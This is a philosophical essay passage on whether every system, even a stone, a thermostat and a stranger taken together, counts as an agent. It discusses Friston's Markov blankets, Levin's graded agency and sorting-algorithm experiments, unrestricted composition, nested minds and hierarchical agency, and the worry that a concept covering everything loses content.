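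It also counts the trio as an agent, at least on the loosest reading. If the stone, the thermostat and the stranger each have a blanket, the three blankets together separate the three interiors from everything else, and the equation above doesn't require the interiors to have anything to do with one another. This is the only theory in this section that gives the aggregate claim any real support, and that support comes from its permissive definition rather than from any observation of the trio doing something.

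Friston's collaborators have known for some time that their theory applies to a wide range of systems. In *The Markov Blankets of Life*, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2018) consider two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Each clock shakes the beam slightly, which nudges the other clock, and eventually the two swing together. The beam acts as a Markov blanket between them, so one can describe each clock as inferring the other's motion. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere" active inference, because a clock responds only to the current push and cannot change how it is coupled to the beam. An organism engages in "adaptive" active inference, because it models future events and can change its relation to its surroundings before trouble arrives. They count only organisms of this kind as autonomous.

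Friston and colleagues (2023), in *Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things*, use "particle" for anything with a blanket, of any size, and distinguish inert particles from active ones and ordinary particles from "strange" ones. In a strange particle, active states don't directly influence internal states, so one can describe the particle as inferring its own actions from what it senses. Friston and colleagues associate the appearance of agency with strange particles. Someone who wants "agent" to exclude the stone can therefore do so within the theory, but must require a particular structure as well as a blanket.

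### Too many systems, or too few

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder*, used the Watt governor to test what it takes for a system to be described as minimising prediction error. The governor has two weights on a shaft spun by a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and close a valve, which slows the engine. Philosophers often use the governor as an example of control without an inner model. Baltieri and colleagues nevertheless wrote a model of the engine for the governor, and derived equations for its "perception" and "action" that reduce prediction error. They concluded that such models may exist only as descriptions for an observer, and that a theory under which virtually any system minimises prediction error may explain little about cognition specifically.

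Defenders of the free energy principle mostly accept that it covers everything. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which also covers everything and which nobody expects to use to distinguish a planet from a pendulum. They say the predictions come from particular models built with the principle, such as a model of how a rat explores a maze. This reply is fair, but it concedes that we learn nothing about a thing merely from the fact that it performs active inference.

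In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) object to treating Markov blankets as real boundaries. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for statistical modelling. A variable's blanket is the set of variables you need in order to estimate it, and you can ignore the rest of the network. Bruineberg and colleagues call these Pearl blankets and distinguish them from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be real boundaries between an organism and the world, like a cell membrane. The mathematics is enough to define only Pearl blankets. The modeller chooses which variables to include and at what level of detail, so a blanket in the model isn't evidence of a boundary in nature without further assumptions.

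Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) that it is fine to model a system as something that models its surroundings, as long as nobody mistakes the model for the system. That defends the practice, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use Markov blankets to find out which agents exist. A trio has a blanket as soon as somebody groups its three members' interiors together, so the blanket can't show that the trio is an agent.

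Aguilera and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* that the principle applies to too few systems. They examined some of the simplest systems it might cover, with weak, linear influences and noise throughout. Even in these, the required blanket and limits on circulating motion held only for a very narrow range of settings. Roughly, a system had to influence its surroundings in the same way as they influenced it, which is highly unusual for living things. They also found a gap in the step from behaviour to inference. The derivation treats the change in the average state as if it were the average of the changes in state, but the two generally differ because a system's history matters.

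Defenders have replied that approximate blankets become more likely in large systems where most parts don't directly affect most others. Friston and colleagues' 2023 paper recasts the theory in terms of whole paths through time. Whether a bacterium meets the revised conditions still needs to be checked.

The complaints about governors and about linear systems are compatible because they concern different versions of the principle. As a style of description, the principle fits almost anything, including a governor, but as a theorem with stated assumptions it may fit few of the things people most want to call agents. Supporters of the universal view therefore can't assume that the theorem applies to everything the style of description fits.

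### Levin's graded account

Michael Levin is a biologist at Tufts University who studies regeneration and development. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he proposes asking how much agency a system has, and of what kind, instead of whether it is an agent.

He argues in part that any line drawn between systems with true cognition and those without it looks arbitrary when examined closely. Evolution never produced a parent without true preferences whose offspring suddenly had them, and bioengineers can build intermediate forms that evolution didn't. He imagines a range from a human brain with some electronics attached, 95 per cent human and 5 per cent robot, to a robot with some cultured human brain cells, with any proportion possible in between. He sees no percentage at which true cognition starts.

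This is a good argument against a sharp line, but a weaker one for the claim that everything has some agency. Builders turn a heap of bricks into a house gradually, and nobody can say which brick made it a house, but a single brick isn't a house to a very small degree. Levin needs a further argument to show that even the simplest things have some agency. For this he turns to the thermostat, or any simple circuit that holds a quantity near a set point. He suggests that it is the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, and adds that a minimal kind of goal-directedness runs through all of physics.

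Levin assigns a system whatever level of agency gives the most efficient prediction and control, which only experiments can determine. He arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. To change a mechanical clock, you have to rebuild part of it. You can change a thermostat's set point without knowing how the heating works. You can train a dog with rewards, and you can sometimes change a person's whole life with an argument. Treating a system as more sophisticated than it is wastes effort, for example on working out what a thermostat hopes for. Treating it as less sophisticated than it is can waste just as much. Nobody could get a pigeon to tell films of dancing from films of martial arts by controlling its neurons one by one, but training works because the pigeon makes most of the necessary changes itself.

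The rule has led to experiments. Biologists usually assume that the only way to change a network of genes that switch one another on and off is to alter the genes or their connections. Other researchers treated models of these networks as learners and found that the models could learn to associate one stimulus with another. Levin hopes that doctors could one day use this by giving drugs in carefully timed pulses. He also points to flatworms, whose heads burst in water containing barium. The worms soon grow new heads that tolerate it, after changing the activity of relatively few genes. They never encounter barium in the wild, so evolution presumably didn't prepare them for it, though Levin allows that their cells may recognise it as similar to a more familiar stress.

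Levin denies that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no model of thermos cognition predicts a thermos better than ordinary thermodynamics does, or helps anyone build a better one. The same is true of a falling stone. This is in some tension with the idea that goal-directedness runs through all of physics. If experiments decide what has agency, a stone has none until someone finds it useful to treat the stone as an agent, and the claim that it has a trace of agency anyway is metaphysical. Levin says that people can pursue his biological hypotheses without accepting the "minds everywhere" part.

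Michael Levin compares very different kinds of agents by the size of the goals each can pursue. He calls the region of space and time that an agent's goals cover its *cognitive light cone*. The name comes from relativity, where nothing outside an event's light cone can affect it or be affected by it. A bacterium's cone is tiny, perhaps covering only the sugar just around it over the next few moments. A rat remembers and plans more, but can't care about what will happen two months from now in the next town. A human can try to influence the state of the planet after her own death. The cone measures the reach of a system's goals, not of its senses, so a telescope doesn't enlarge an astronomer's cone unless she wants something to happen in the places she observes.

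The light cone also gives Levin a reason to exclude the trio. He says a Self, his word for a unified agent, must be able to pursue goals, hold memories and be rewarded or punished on a larger scale than any of its parts can. A salamander's body qualifies because it regrows a leg to the right length, a goal that no single cell pursues. A firm might qualify if it carries out a plan that none of its employees could hold or pursue alone. The trio has no goal beyond the stranger's own, and grouping her with a stone and a thermostat doesn't extend her reach. So Levin supports the degree claim for a vast range of systems, and perhaps for all matter, but not the aggregate claim.

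In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) try to make the scale more exact by defining biological intelligence as efficiency in searching a space of possible solutions. Measured efficiency then depends heavily on what the search is compared with. If the comparison is with random movement, a falling stone scores fairly well, because it reaches the ground much faster than it would by moving at random.

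Leventov uses "agent" very broadly in his writing on AI alignment. He takes this breadth from Friston's principle and uses Levin's scale to pick out the agents that deserve attention. He accepts that, because a blanket has two sides, an agent's surroundings are also an agent, with the original agent as *their* surroundings. He treats the free energy principle as the default theory of any agent, and would replace it with something more specific where, for instance, the agent is playing chess or can't rewire itself. He also argues that AI systems designed to store their beliefs openly, in a setting that rewards only open beliefs, would have nothing pushing them to keep secret ones. That may be right, but the conclusion follows from the design and the rewards, whether or not he calls the systems agents.

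### Numbers that sort themselves

Living cells are complicated, so a sceptic can always suspect that an undiscovered mechanism explains what they do. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) therefore looked for unexpected abilities in procedures too simple to contain a hidden mechanism. They used the short algorithms that computing students learn for putting a list of numbers in order.

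Zhang and colleagues sorted lists of numbers by giving each number its own rule, instead of using the usual central program to move them around. Under the "bubble" rule, a number swaps with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Under "insertion", it moves left past a larger neighbour, but only once everything to its left is in order. Under "selection", its target is the far left position, and the target shifts one place to the right whenever a smaller number is already there. All three rules sorted lists of 100 numbers.

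The researchers then broke some of the numbers so that they couldn't move themselves. Lists of self-moving numbers ended up with fewer errors than centrally sorted lists. They also sometimes became less ordered before becoming more so, which Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification. The researchers contrast this with an example from the psychologist William James, in which two magnets separated by a piece of wood never back away from each other to get round it. Their index of delayed gratification compares the order a list gains after a setback with the order it lost. Under the bubble rule, the index rose from 0.24 with no broken numbers to 0.37 with three, and under the insertion rule it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. It showed no clear trend under the selection rule.

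Zhang and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the lists backtrack in response to obstacles rather than merely wander, and the figures support that much. But the rules contain no step for checking progress or noticing a broken neighbour, and the centrally sorted lists showed a similar trend. Nobody attributes patience to water because it rises further behind a higher dam before spilling over.

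The result that attracted the most attention came from mixing rules. The researchers gave each number one of two rules at random and measured how often neighbours had the same rule. This proportion started at 0.5, rose, and then had to return to 0.5 by the end, because a number's value had nothing to do with its rule. As a control, they gave the numbers two labels but the same rule.

| Mixture | Peak share, different rules | Peak share, same rule with two labels |
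|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The control runs are the right baseline, and compared with them the effect looks smaller than a rise from 0.5 would suggest. For bubble and insertion, the gap is 0.04, about one standard deviation of the control runs. Zhang and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, which is possible even for a small gap over 100 runs.

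Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in efficiency can explain the clustering. Selection needs about 1,100 steps to sort a list, while the other two rules need more than 2,400. Numbers following the faster rule reach the right area early and are grouped together until the rest catch up. To test this, the researchers used lists with ten copies of each value, so that the final order would not force clusters apart. The clusters lasted in both mixtures that included selection, with final shares of 0.65 and 0.70, but not in the mixture of bubble and insertion, whose speeds are nearly equal. (The researchers describe both final shares as higher than the peaks for unique values, although 0.65 is lower than 0.72.) Yet they also write that the numbers act as though they had a strong affinity for each other, and that emergent behaviour aims for a particular level of clustering. By Levin's own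 rule, they should drop the claim about affinity, since speed alone predicts which clusters will last.

In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the anonymous user vladiim relays a different objection from the podcaster Brett Hall. Hall objects that once each number follows its own rule, nobody is studying the original algorithm any more, and the experiment becomes another simulation in which simple local rules produce surprising patterns, as in John Conway's Game of Life from 1970. This seems right about the clustering, which can't arise in a list with one central controller. It doesn't apply to the backtracking, which the centrally controlled versions also showed.

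Other recent critics object to the breadth of Levin's vocabulary or to his metaphysics. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* notes that by 2024 he was arguing that even memories can count as agents. It sets that usage aside and reserves "agency" for systems that deliberate using a model of the world, because theories of free will are about that kind of agency. It also accepts that different fields may need different concepts, so its disagreement with Levin is mostly about which concept the word should name.

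Levin goes further in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, suggesting that minds are patterns from a non-physical realm that enter, or "ingress" (Whitehead's term) into, physical bodies, including non-living ones. *Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), a blog essay, replies that physical constraints are enough to explain the abilities Levin cites. On its account, similar patterns turn up in very different materials because similar constraints are at work in them, and mathematics describes those constraints without causing anything. The sorting lists support this reply, since everything they did followed from rules the researchers had written. Levin's practical rule doesn't depend on which view is right. If treating a salamander's cells as though they were trying to build a leg helps someone regrow one, it helps whether or not the leg has a counterpart in a Platonic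 realm.

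## Arbitrary collections and agents within agents

Most theories that find agency throughout nature don't treat the collection of a stone, a thermostat and a stranger in Lima as an agent. Defenders of the view that everything is an agent must do so, because their argument applies to any collection of things. They therefore have to hold that the three together make up something whose behavior could fit a goal.

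### When things make up a further thing

Peter van Inwagen asked in his 1990 book *Material Beings* under what conditions two or more objects make up a further object. He called this the Special Composition Question. Iron girders make up the Eiffel Tower, but hardly anybody thinks that the Eiffel Tower and the Great Pyramid of Giza make up a third monument. The difference between these cases is surprisingly hard to explain.

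The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* reviews attempts to say when objects make up a further object. If they did so whenever they touched, two people shaking hands would create a new object that vanished when they let go. Requiring a stronger bond doesn't help, since gluing their hands together permanently would still leave just two people. Contact isn't necessary either, because the two halves of a bikini don't touch, and neither do Hawaii and the rest of the United States. Van Inwagen concluded that objects make up a further one only when their activity together constitutes a life. In his view, the bacterium and the stranger exist, but there is no stone, thermostat or trio, only particles in various arrangements.

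Few philosophers followed him. The most popular answer is *unrestricted composition*, the view that any things whatever make up a further thing. David Lewis, its best-known defender, illustrated it with the trout-turkey, which is made up of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey, each still attached to the rest of its animal.

Lewis had an argument for believing in such a creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on parts and wholes illustrates it with the cells of a human body. Neighbouring cells are less than a nanometre apart and make up a body. If they are moved apart a nanometre at a time until they are a kilometre from one another, they seem to make up nothing, yet no single nanometre seems to be the point where the body stopped existing. Lewis thought the boundary couldn't be vague, as most people would say it is, because either a further thing exists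 or it doesn't. If every sharp boundary is arbitrary and no boundary can be vague, then composition happens always or never. Lewis took it as obvious that it sometimes happens, so he concluded that it always does.

One can resist this. Ned Markosian accepts a sharp boundary and says that nothing explains why it falls where it does. A growing number of philosophers hold that things never compose a whole, so only things without parts exist. Mellor (2006), in *Wholes and Parts*, argues that different kinds of entity stand in different part-whole relations, so unrestricted composition is true of sets and propositions but not of everything.

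Even if Lewis is right that any objects make up an object, it doesn't follow that any agents make up an agent. Similarly, two primes seldom add up to a prime, even though any two whole numbers add up to a whole number. A defender of the universal view also can't simply replace "object" with "agent" in Lewis's argument, which needs the premise that existence doesn't come in degrees. Agency plausibly does come in degrees, and many people who find it everywhere insist that it does. Someone who wants to deny agency to the scattered cells can therefore say that it faded as they drifted apart.

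### What the trio does

Suppose, then, that the trio exists. One might still complain that it does nothing itself, and that only its members do things.

Some philosophers hold that a whole is just its parts counted together. A shopper with a six-pack of orange juice can use the queue for six items or fewer, because the pack doesn't count as a seventh item. On this view, the behaviour of the trio of stone, thermostat and stranger is just the behaviour of its members, so someone who calls the trio an agent is describing only those three things.

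Trenton Merricks draws a harsher conclusion from a baseball that smashes a window. He argues that the atoms in the ball are enough to break the glass, so the ball itself contributes nothing, and he infers that there are no baseballs. The same reasoning would imply that the trio doesn't exist. It also casts doubt on the stranger's existence, since her cells seem to do everything she does. Merricks exempts human beings, but anybody who borrows his argument has to defend that exemption. Amie Thomasson replies that a ball and its atoms don't compete as causes the way two bullets from a firing squad do, because nobody can throw the ball without throwing the atoms.

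So the complaint that the trio is "only the sum of its members" needs sharpening before it can count against the trio and spare the stranger. One way to do this is to look at policies. Let $s_1, s_2, s_3$ be the situations of the three members and $a_1, a_2, a_3$ their actions. The trio's policy breaks up into three separate ones:

$$\pi(a_1,a_2,a_3 \mid s_1,s_2,s_3) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid s_1)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid s_2)\,\pi_3(a_3 \mid s_3).$$

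The thermostat reacts to its room, the stranger reacts to her traffic light, and neither reacts to the other. The stranger's policy can't be split into independent parts like this, because her feet respond to what her eyes see.

Suppose three members can each be in two situations, have two possible actions, and respond only to their own situation. Each member then has four deterministic policies, so the three together are limited to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. A system that could coordinate all three would have eight joint situations and eight joint actions, and so $8^8$, or 16,777,216, deterministic policies.

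This is a reasonable sense in which the trio has no actions of its own, but it is an imperfect test of whether a group acts as one. Two burglars who agree on a plan and then work separately all day also have policies that break up into separate parts, yet they are carrying out a single plan. The universal view doesn't require coordination anyway. A rubber-stamp function, which rewards whatever a system does, fits both kinds of policy equally well.

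### Heaps and armies

Leibniz would have rejected an earlier step in the argument. In his letters to the theologian Antoine Arnauld in 1686 and 1687, he contrasted true unities with aggregates such as a heap of stones, a flock or an army, which owe their unity to the mind that groups their members. He wrote that what is not truly *one* being is not truly a *being*. His example was a pair of diamonds, one belonging to the Grand Duke of Tuscany and the other to the Great Mogul. Neither giving the pair a single name nor bringing the diamonds together until they touched would make them one substance.

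Panpsychists can use this contrast to deny that the heap has a mind, because they think there is a fact about whether it feels like anything to be the heap, regardless of which groupings people find convenient.

Leibniz's move works for agency if agency is a power inside a thing, as it is for Goff's particles. It fails if fitting a goal is enough for agency, because a list of movements fits a goal equally well whether it describes one being or three. Anyone who wants to make the move therefore has to deny that fitting a goal is enough.

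Leibniz classed armies with heaps. That seems right about feeling, since few people suppose that an army has sensations besides those of its soldiers. But an army advances, holds a bridge, and changes its plan when its scouts return, so it looks much more like an agent than a heap does. If some collections are agents and others aren't, the line probably falls between heaps and armies. Leibniz's kind of unity can't be what separates them, because both lack it.

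### How many agents there would be

If $n$ things share no parts, they can form $2^n - 1$ non-empty collections, because each thing is either in or out of a collection and one of the $2^n$ combinations leaves everything out. On the universal view, each of these collections is an agent.

| Number of things | Non-empty collections | Collections that include a given thing | Most groups in a tidy hierarchy |
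|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 512 | 19 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 536,870,912 | 59 |

A hierarchy is tidy if any two of its groups are either separate or one inside the other, as when every soldier belongs to one platoon and every platoon to one company. Thirty soldiers can form at most 59 groups in a tidy hierarchy, counting each soldier as a group of one.

Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, calculates the number of possible collections of atoms in the observable universe. There are roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, which gives about $2^{10^{80}}$ collections, a number with some $3 \times 10^{79}$ digits.

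The result is fractal, with the same arrangement at every scale. The stranger has subagents, which are agents that are parts of her, and she is herself a subagent of the trio, which is one of her superagents. But the phrase "agents within agents" can mislead, because most pairs of these agents overlap without either containing the other. Ten things give 522,753 pairs of different collections. One collection contains the other in about 11 per cent of these pairs, the two share nothing in about 5 per cent, and they overlap only partly in the remaining 84 per cent.

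The definition also gives no special status to any level, including the one at which people live. A single thing, a pair and all ten together each qualify as agents. When one of the ten things moves, 512 agents have done something, because 512 of the possible collections include that thing.

### Loose hairs and lowest levels

These figures assume that we know where each of the ten things ends. Peter Unger's *problem of the many*, from 1980, makes that doubtful. The stranger in Lima has a hair about to fall out. She might be the object that includes the hair or the very similar object that doesn't, and we have no better reason to pick one than the other. With twenty such hairs there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, candidates, all crossing the same street.

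Lewis and others answer that nobody ever decided exactly which of these objects the stranger's name refers to, and that for nearly every purpose it doesn't matter. This is a sensible account of names, but it doesn't reduce the number of agents. Each of these objects behaves in a way that fits a goal, so on the universal view over a million agents are crossing the road.

*Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature*, a blog post whose author warns that it may be very wrong in places, argues that agents can't be made of smaller agents all the way down, because structures can't contain equally complex structures forever. It puts tools at the bottom, such as hammers, bones and ribosomes, which have a purpose but no goal. The next level is simple agents with one fixed goal, such as bacteria and thermostats, followed by complex agents that balance several goals, such as foxes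 and corporations.

Agents can be nested within agents forever without mathematical contradiction. Lewis called matter in which every part has smaller parts "gunk", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a consistent model of it in which regions of space contain ever smaller regions. To conclude that there is a lowest level of agents, one needs the further premise that an agent's parts eventually become too simple to be agents. This is plausible for bacteria, but defenders of the universal view won't accept it, because they count anything with behaviour as an agent, even a hammer. On their view, the smallest particles, if there are any, are agents without subagents, and otherwise the nesting never ends.

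Unrestricted composition also implies that there is a largest thing, made up of everything there is. If everything is an agent, then so is this thing, although it has nothing outside itself to act on or respond to.

The blog post also asks how the goals of the parts turn into the goals of the whole, since nothing about white blood cells suggests a desire to read a good book. This is a real question about people, but it doesn't arise for someone who fits a rubber-stamp function to each collection separately. The reader and each cell get their own functions, and nobody has to explain how those functions are related.

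### Whose interests count

Tomasik came to nested minds through ethics. A utilitarian adds up the welfare of individuals, and so has to know what counts as an individual. Tomasik considers a thought experiment in which the people of China telephone one another to carry out the same processes as a brain. If the whole thinks, there are at least two layers of minds, since the citizens remain conscious during the calls. He then has to decide whether "China minus one person", which leaves out a citizen whose calls hardly matter, is a further mind with a moral claim of its own. He can't easily deny that it is, because he thinks every subsystem of the universe is conscious to some degree.

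He tries several remedies and likes none of them. He could count only the smallest minds, but that leaves out the collective mind. Counting only the largest leaves out the citizens. Counting every subset of the universe would include oddities such as half of his brain plus half of the brain of someone on the other side of the planet. Requiring the parts to be connected excludes that combination but still allows his body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead. He could look for the smallest system that produces each kind of experience, but there might be astronomically many kinds. For now he picks out the most obvious individuals at each obvious level, an approach he calls "hacky".

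Counting every collection is less disastrous than it sounds if collections have no welfare beyond that of their members. Let $w_i$ be the welfare of person $i$, and add up the welfare of every collection $A$ of $n$ people:

$$\sum_{A} \sum_{i \in A} w_i = 2^{n-1} \sum_i w_i.$$

With ten people, each counts 512 times. Since this is true of everyone, the comparison between any two outcomes for the same people doesn't change.

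Unger's near-duplicates cause more trouble. If a man has ten more loose hairs than his neighbour, there are 1,024 times as many versions of him, and counting each version separately would make his headache a thousand times worse than his neighbour's. Some philosophers avoid this by counting each pain once, however many overlapping subjects feel it. But if two friends were linked so that both felt a hammer hit one shared hand, most people would want to count two victims. A possible answer is that each friend also has fears and memories about the blow that the other doesn't share.

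The corresponding worry about agents, rather than minds, would be that a billion collections have a billion sets of goals, and that we ought to weigh them all. The rubber-stamp function makes this worry fairly easy to dismiss. It gives a system the maximum score whatever happens, so even a prisoner in chains is doing as well as possible. Goals that are met whatever happens can't be interests. To weigh the interests of agents, we must first be able to distinguish what matters to a system from the goals an observer assigned to it afterwards.

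### Choosing the levels

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, thinks that agents can contain other agents but that not every collection is an agent. *Hierarchical Agency*, which he wrote as a conversation with the AI model Claude, starts from corporations and their departments, and states and their citizens. He counts a collection as an agent when it is useful to predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it, and he is interested in systems where this is useful at two or more levels. In the conversation, an ant colony counts as an agent, while a random crowd probably doesn't. He admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real superagent from agents that merely happen to be together.

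He thinks the subject lacks its mathematics, much as the study of conflict did before game theory. A good formalism, in his view, would meet three requirements:

- It should use the same type of object at every level. If people vote and the result is a contract, the theory has failed, because a contract isn't an agent.
- It should be able to describe real situations, including conflict between levels and a superagent that gains agency at its members' expense.
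- Its objects should represent something like intentions.

The universal view automatically meets the same-type requirement, since on that view agents always make up an agent. It accounts poorly for conflict between an agent and its members, at least if whatever an agent does is counted as its goal. When a firm works its staff to exhaustion, the firm and each exhausted employee then achieve their goals fully, so by this measure no one has lost anything.

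Existing theories meet some of these requirements. Kulveit finds that Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames formalism suits actions better than beliefs or goals. He likes that active inference describes everything as a kind of belief. But he told Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that he wasn't sure whether trying to explain everything by the free energy principle was too ambitious. He compared the theory's unfinished state to that of physics in the 1920s.

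A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* sketched a small model that shows what selectivity might look like. Suppose a system chooses $d$ from a set of decisions, and that this choice and the state of the world $w$ together determine the probability of each outcome $o$, written $G(d,w)$. The system has intent in choosing $d^*$ if someone can find a belief $\zeta$ and a utility function $u$ that make $d^*$ its *only* best choice:

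$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \zeta(d),\; o \sim G(d,w)}\big[u(o)\big] \text{ is highest at } d = d^* \text{ and nowhere else.}$$

The belief may depend on the decision, as when a player expects her opponent to read her face.

Ana and Ben each have to show heads or tails, and each may toss a coin to decide. Both toss. Tossing makes sense for Ana if she wants the coins to match and expects Ben to show the opposite of anything she picks deliberately, because tossing gives her an even chance of a match and picking gives her none. It makes sense for Ben if he wants the coins to differ and expects Ana to match anything he picks deliberately. So both have intent. As a pair, however, they produce each of the four possible results with probability one quarter, so the value of tossing to the pair is the average value of the four results. At least one result is as good as that average, so the pair could do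 just as well by choosing it outright. Tossing is therefore never the pair's only best choice, so the pair has no intent.

The pair is a collection of agents that isn't itself an agent. This result depends on two features of the model. Ties are forbidden, which rules out a constant utility function, and outcomes don't record whether anyone tossed a coin. If they did, the pair would again count as having intent, because a utility function could simply favour whatever the pair does.

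The trio, though, passes the test if its utility function is the sum of its members' utility functions. None of the three affects what the others care about, so when each does best for itself, the sum is also as high as it can be. (The stone has only one option, so that option is its best.) Under this model, three unconnected things therefore form an agent, but two rivals who are watching each other closely do not. The reviewer calls the model "extremely simplistic", and it doesn't yet capture the difference between a superagent and a mere assortment.

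Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has been looking for something similar. In 2025 he argued for a *scale-free* theory of intelligent agency, one that would apply to the parts of a mind as well as to companies, countries and civilisations. He thinks the two best candidates, expected utility maximisation and active inference, both fall short. In his view, active inference lacks a good account of bargaining between goals within one agent, which is essential because the biggest obstacle to achieving a goal is often another goal. According to someone responding to remarks Ngo made at a conference, he now thinks of an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents.

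A scale-free theory of agency doesn't imply that everything is an agent. The laws of supply and demand may hold for both a village fair and world trade, but that doesn't make every set of people a market. The trio isn't a coalition, because its members don't cooperate.

One commenter doubts that a single theory for every scale could predict much of what we care about, and expects the details to depend on selection. A company can plan about ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt it sooner, and ants in a colony mostly cooperate because selection acts on them together. Even rules like these wouldn't explain how millions of people run a country with a space programme.

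Kulveit had said that one can reasonably model a human mind as a composite of subagents, and that he expected the same of the first artificial general intelligence. Another commenter replied that the human mind fits this picture very poorly, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter accepted that one can model a mind this way, but thought the model was of little use, and added that the parts of an AI system might also have different abilities and tendencies without being agents.

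Kulveit offers a partial answer. He points out that the higher level needn't be the stronger one. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, is a superagent but not a powerful one. He also expects a mathematical theory to help people specify how a system's values may fairly change, and to hold up better than an instruction in ordinary language as systems become more capable. These are reasons to want the theory, but they don't show that hunger and ambition are subagents of the person who has them. By Kulveit's own test, the commenter is right if treating them as agents doesn't help predict anyone's behaviour. Psychologists could investigate that disagreement, whereas the universal view counts hunger as an agent whatever they find.

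### Whether the numbers refute the view

Markosian rejects unrestricted composition simply because it implies far more objects than common sense allows, and one could reject the universal view on the same grounds. On that view, no world could contain exactly two agents, because any two separate agents would together make up a third.

Lewis defended the trout-turkey by saying that we ignore most objects when we speak. A man who tells the police that a mugger took all his money means all the money he had on him. Perhaps a teacher who says there are two agents in the room is likewise ignoring the pair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Daniel Korman. If an officer asks whether the mugger took every penny he owned, the man will see at once that he was speaking loosely, but he will be baffled if the officer asks about the object made of the left half of one banknote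 and the right half of another. The teacher would be just as baffled by a question about the pair. So Lewis probably hasn't described what people mean, though people can be wrong about what exists.

Cutter treats such a crowd as a refutation of physicalism in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*. He says that there is exactly one conscious being in your vicinity, you, but that if physicalism were true, your head would be conscious too, and so would all of you except your left little finger. A physicalist may reject the premise that you are the only one, but it has some plausibility, because each of us seems to know from the inside that we are alone in here. Nobody has that sort of knowledge about the number of agents in a chair. If "agent" means only a thing whose behaviour fits some goal, we count agents by counting such things, and a large total is surprising, but it doesn't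 refute the view.

Counting every collection as an agent causes a problem if the word "agent" keeps any of its usual meaning. Suppose one of ten people in a room broke the window and a detective wants to know which agent did it. If every group of these people is an agent, 512 agents include the culprit. The detective wants the one whose only member is the culprit, but the universal view gives her no reason to prefer it.

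A defender may say that the other 511 are agents only to a tiny degree. Tomasik takes this view of concepts in general. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), he held that any system resembles any concept at least slightly, so that even an electron is furniture to some minute extent. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed him, thought the resemblance becomes indistinguishable from zero in cases so far from the ordinary ones. It is hard to see what could settle this, and the ordinary use of a concept like furniture doesn't depend on the answer.

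The number of agents, then, doesn't show that the universal view is false. The more serious worry is that the additional agents add little. The stone, the thermostat and the stranger form seven collections, counting each one alone, and someone who knows what the three members do already knows what the other four collections do.

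## The objection that a concept covering everything says nothing

If everything is an agent, you learn nothing about a thing from hearing that it is one. Most people accept this objection immediately, and it is nearly right. But it mixes up three separate points, about definitions, information and causes, and a defender of the universal view can answer some of them better than others.

### Definitions that thin out

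The *Port-Royal Logic*, a 1662 textbook by Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, distinguishes an idea's content from its extension, the things it applies to. Logicians took from this the rule that content shrinks as extension grows. "Mammal" implies milk, lungs and a backbone. If we widen the concept to "vertebrate" to include trout, we lose the milk and the lungs, and if we widen it again to "animal" to include worms, we lose the backbone.

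The political scientist Giovanni Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, applied the rule to social science. His colleagues were using concepts designed for Western countries to describe dozens of newly independent ones. They could do this honestly by dropping whatever attributes the new cases lacked. As Mair (2008) puts it, researchers lighten their concepts so that they "may travel farther". Sartori objected to *conceptual stretching*, in which researchers extend the word to new cases but keep the attributes those cases lack, so readers wrongly assume the new cases have them.

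The universal view can be reached legitimately by removing requirements, one at a time, from the philosophers' concept of an agent, which acts on intentions. Dropping intentions admits the bacterium, dropping metabolism admits the thermostat, dropping feedback admits the stone, and dropping the connection between parts admits the trio of stone, thermostat and stranger. The only remaining requirement is behaviour that fits some goal, and all behaviour meets it. By Sartori's standards, the resulting concept has very little content but is not misused. It becomes stretching if someone calls a stone an agent and then expects listeners to draw conclusions about what the stone is trying to do.

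In *Comparing and Miscomparing*, Sartori (1991) also used the name "cat-dogs" for classes whose members have too little in common for any general law to hold of them. Someone who lumps cats and dogs together, for example, will never find out whether cat-dogs bark. A class that contains stones, firms and the trio seems to be a very broad class of this kind.

The rule about content works best for concepts with a fixed list of attributes, and agency may not be one of those. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, treat goal-directedness as a family resemblance, Wittgenstein's term for a group whose members have overlapping features but no defining set. They list 26 characteristics that go with intelligence, from persistence to morality. Such a concept can cover new cases without losing an attribute each time, because it never required most of them. That makes it harder to say when the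 concept has become too thin, but the objection still applies to a concept that covers everything.

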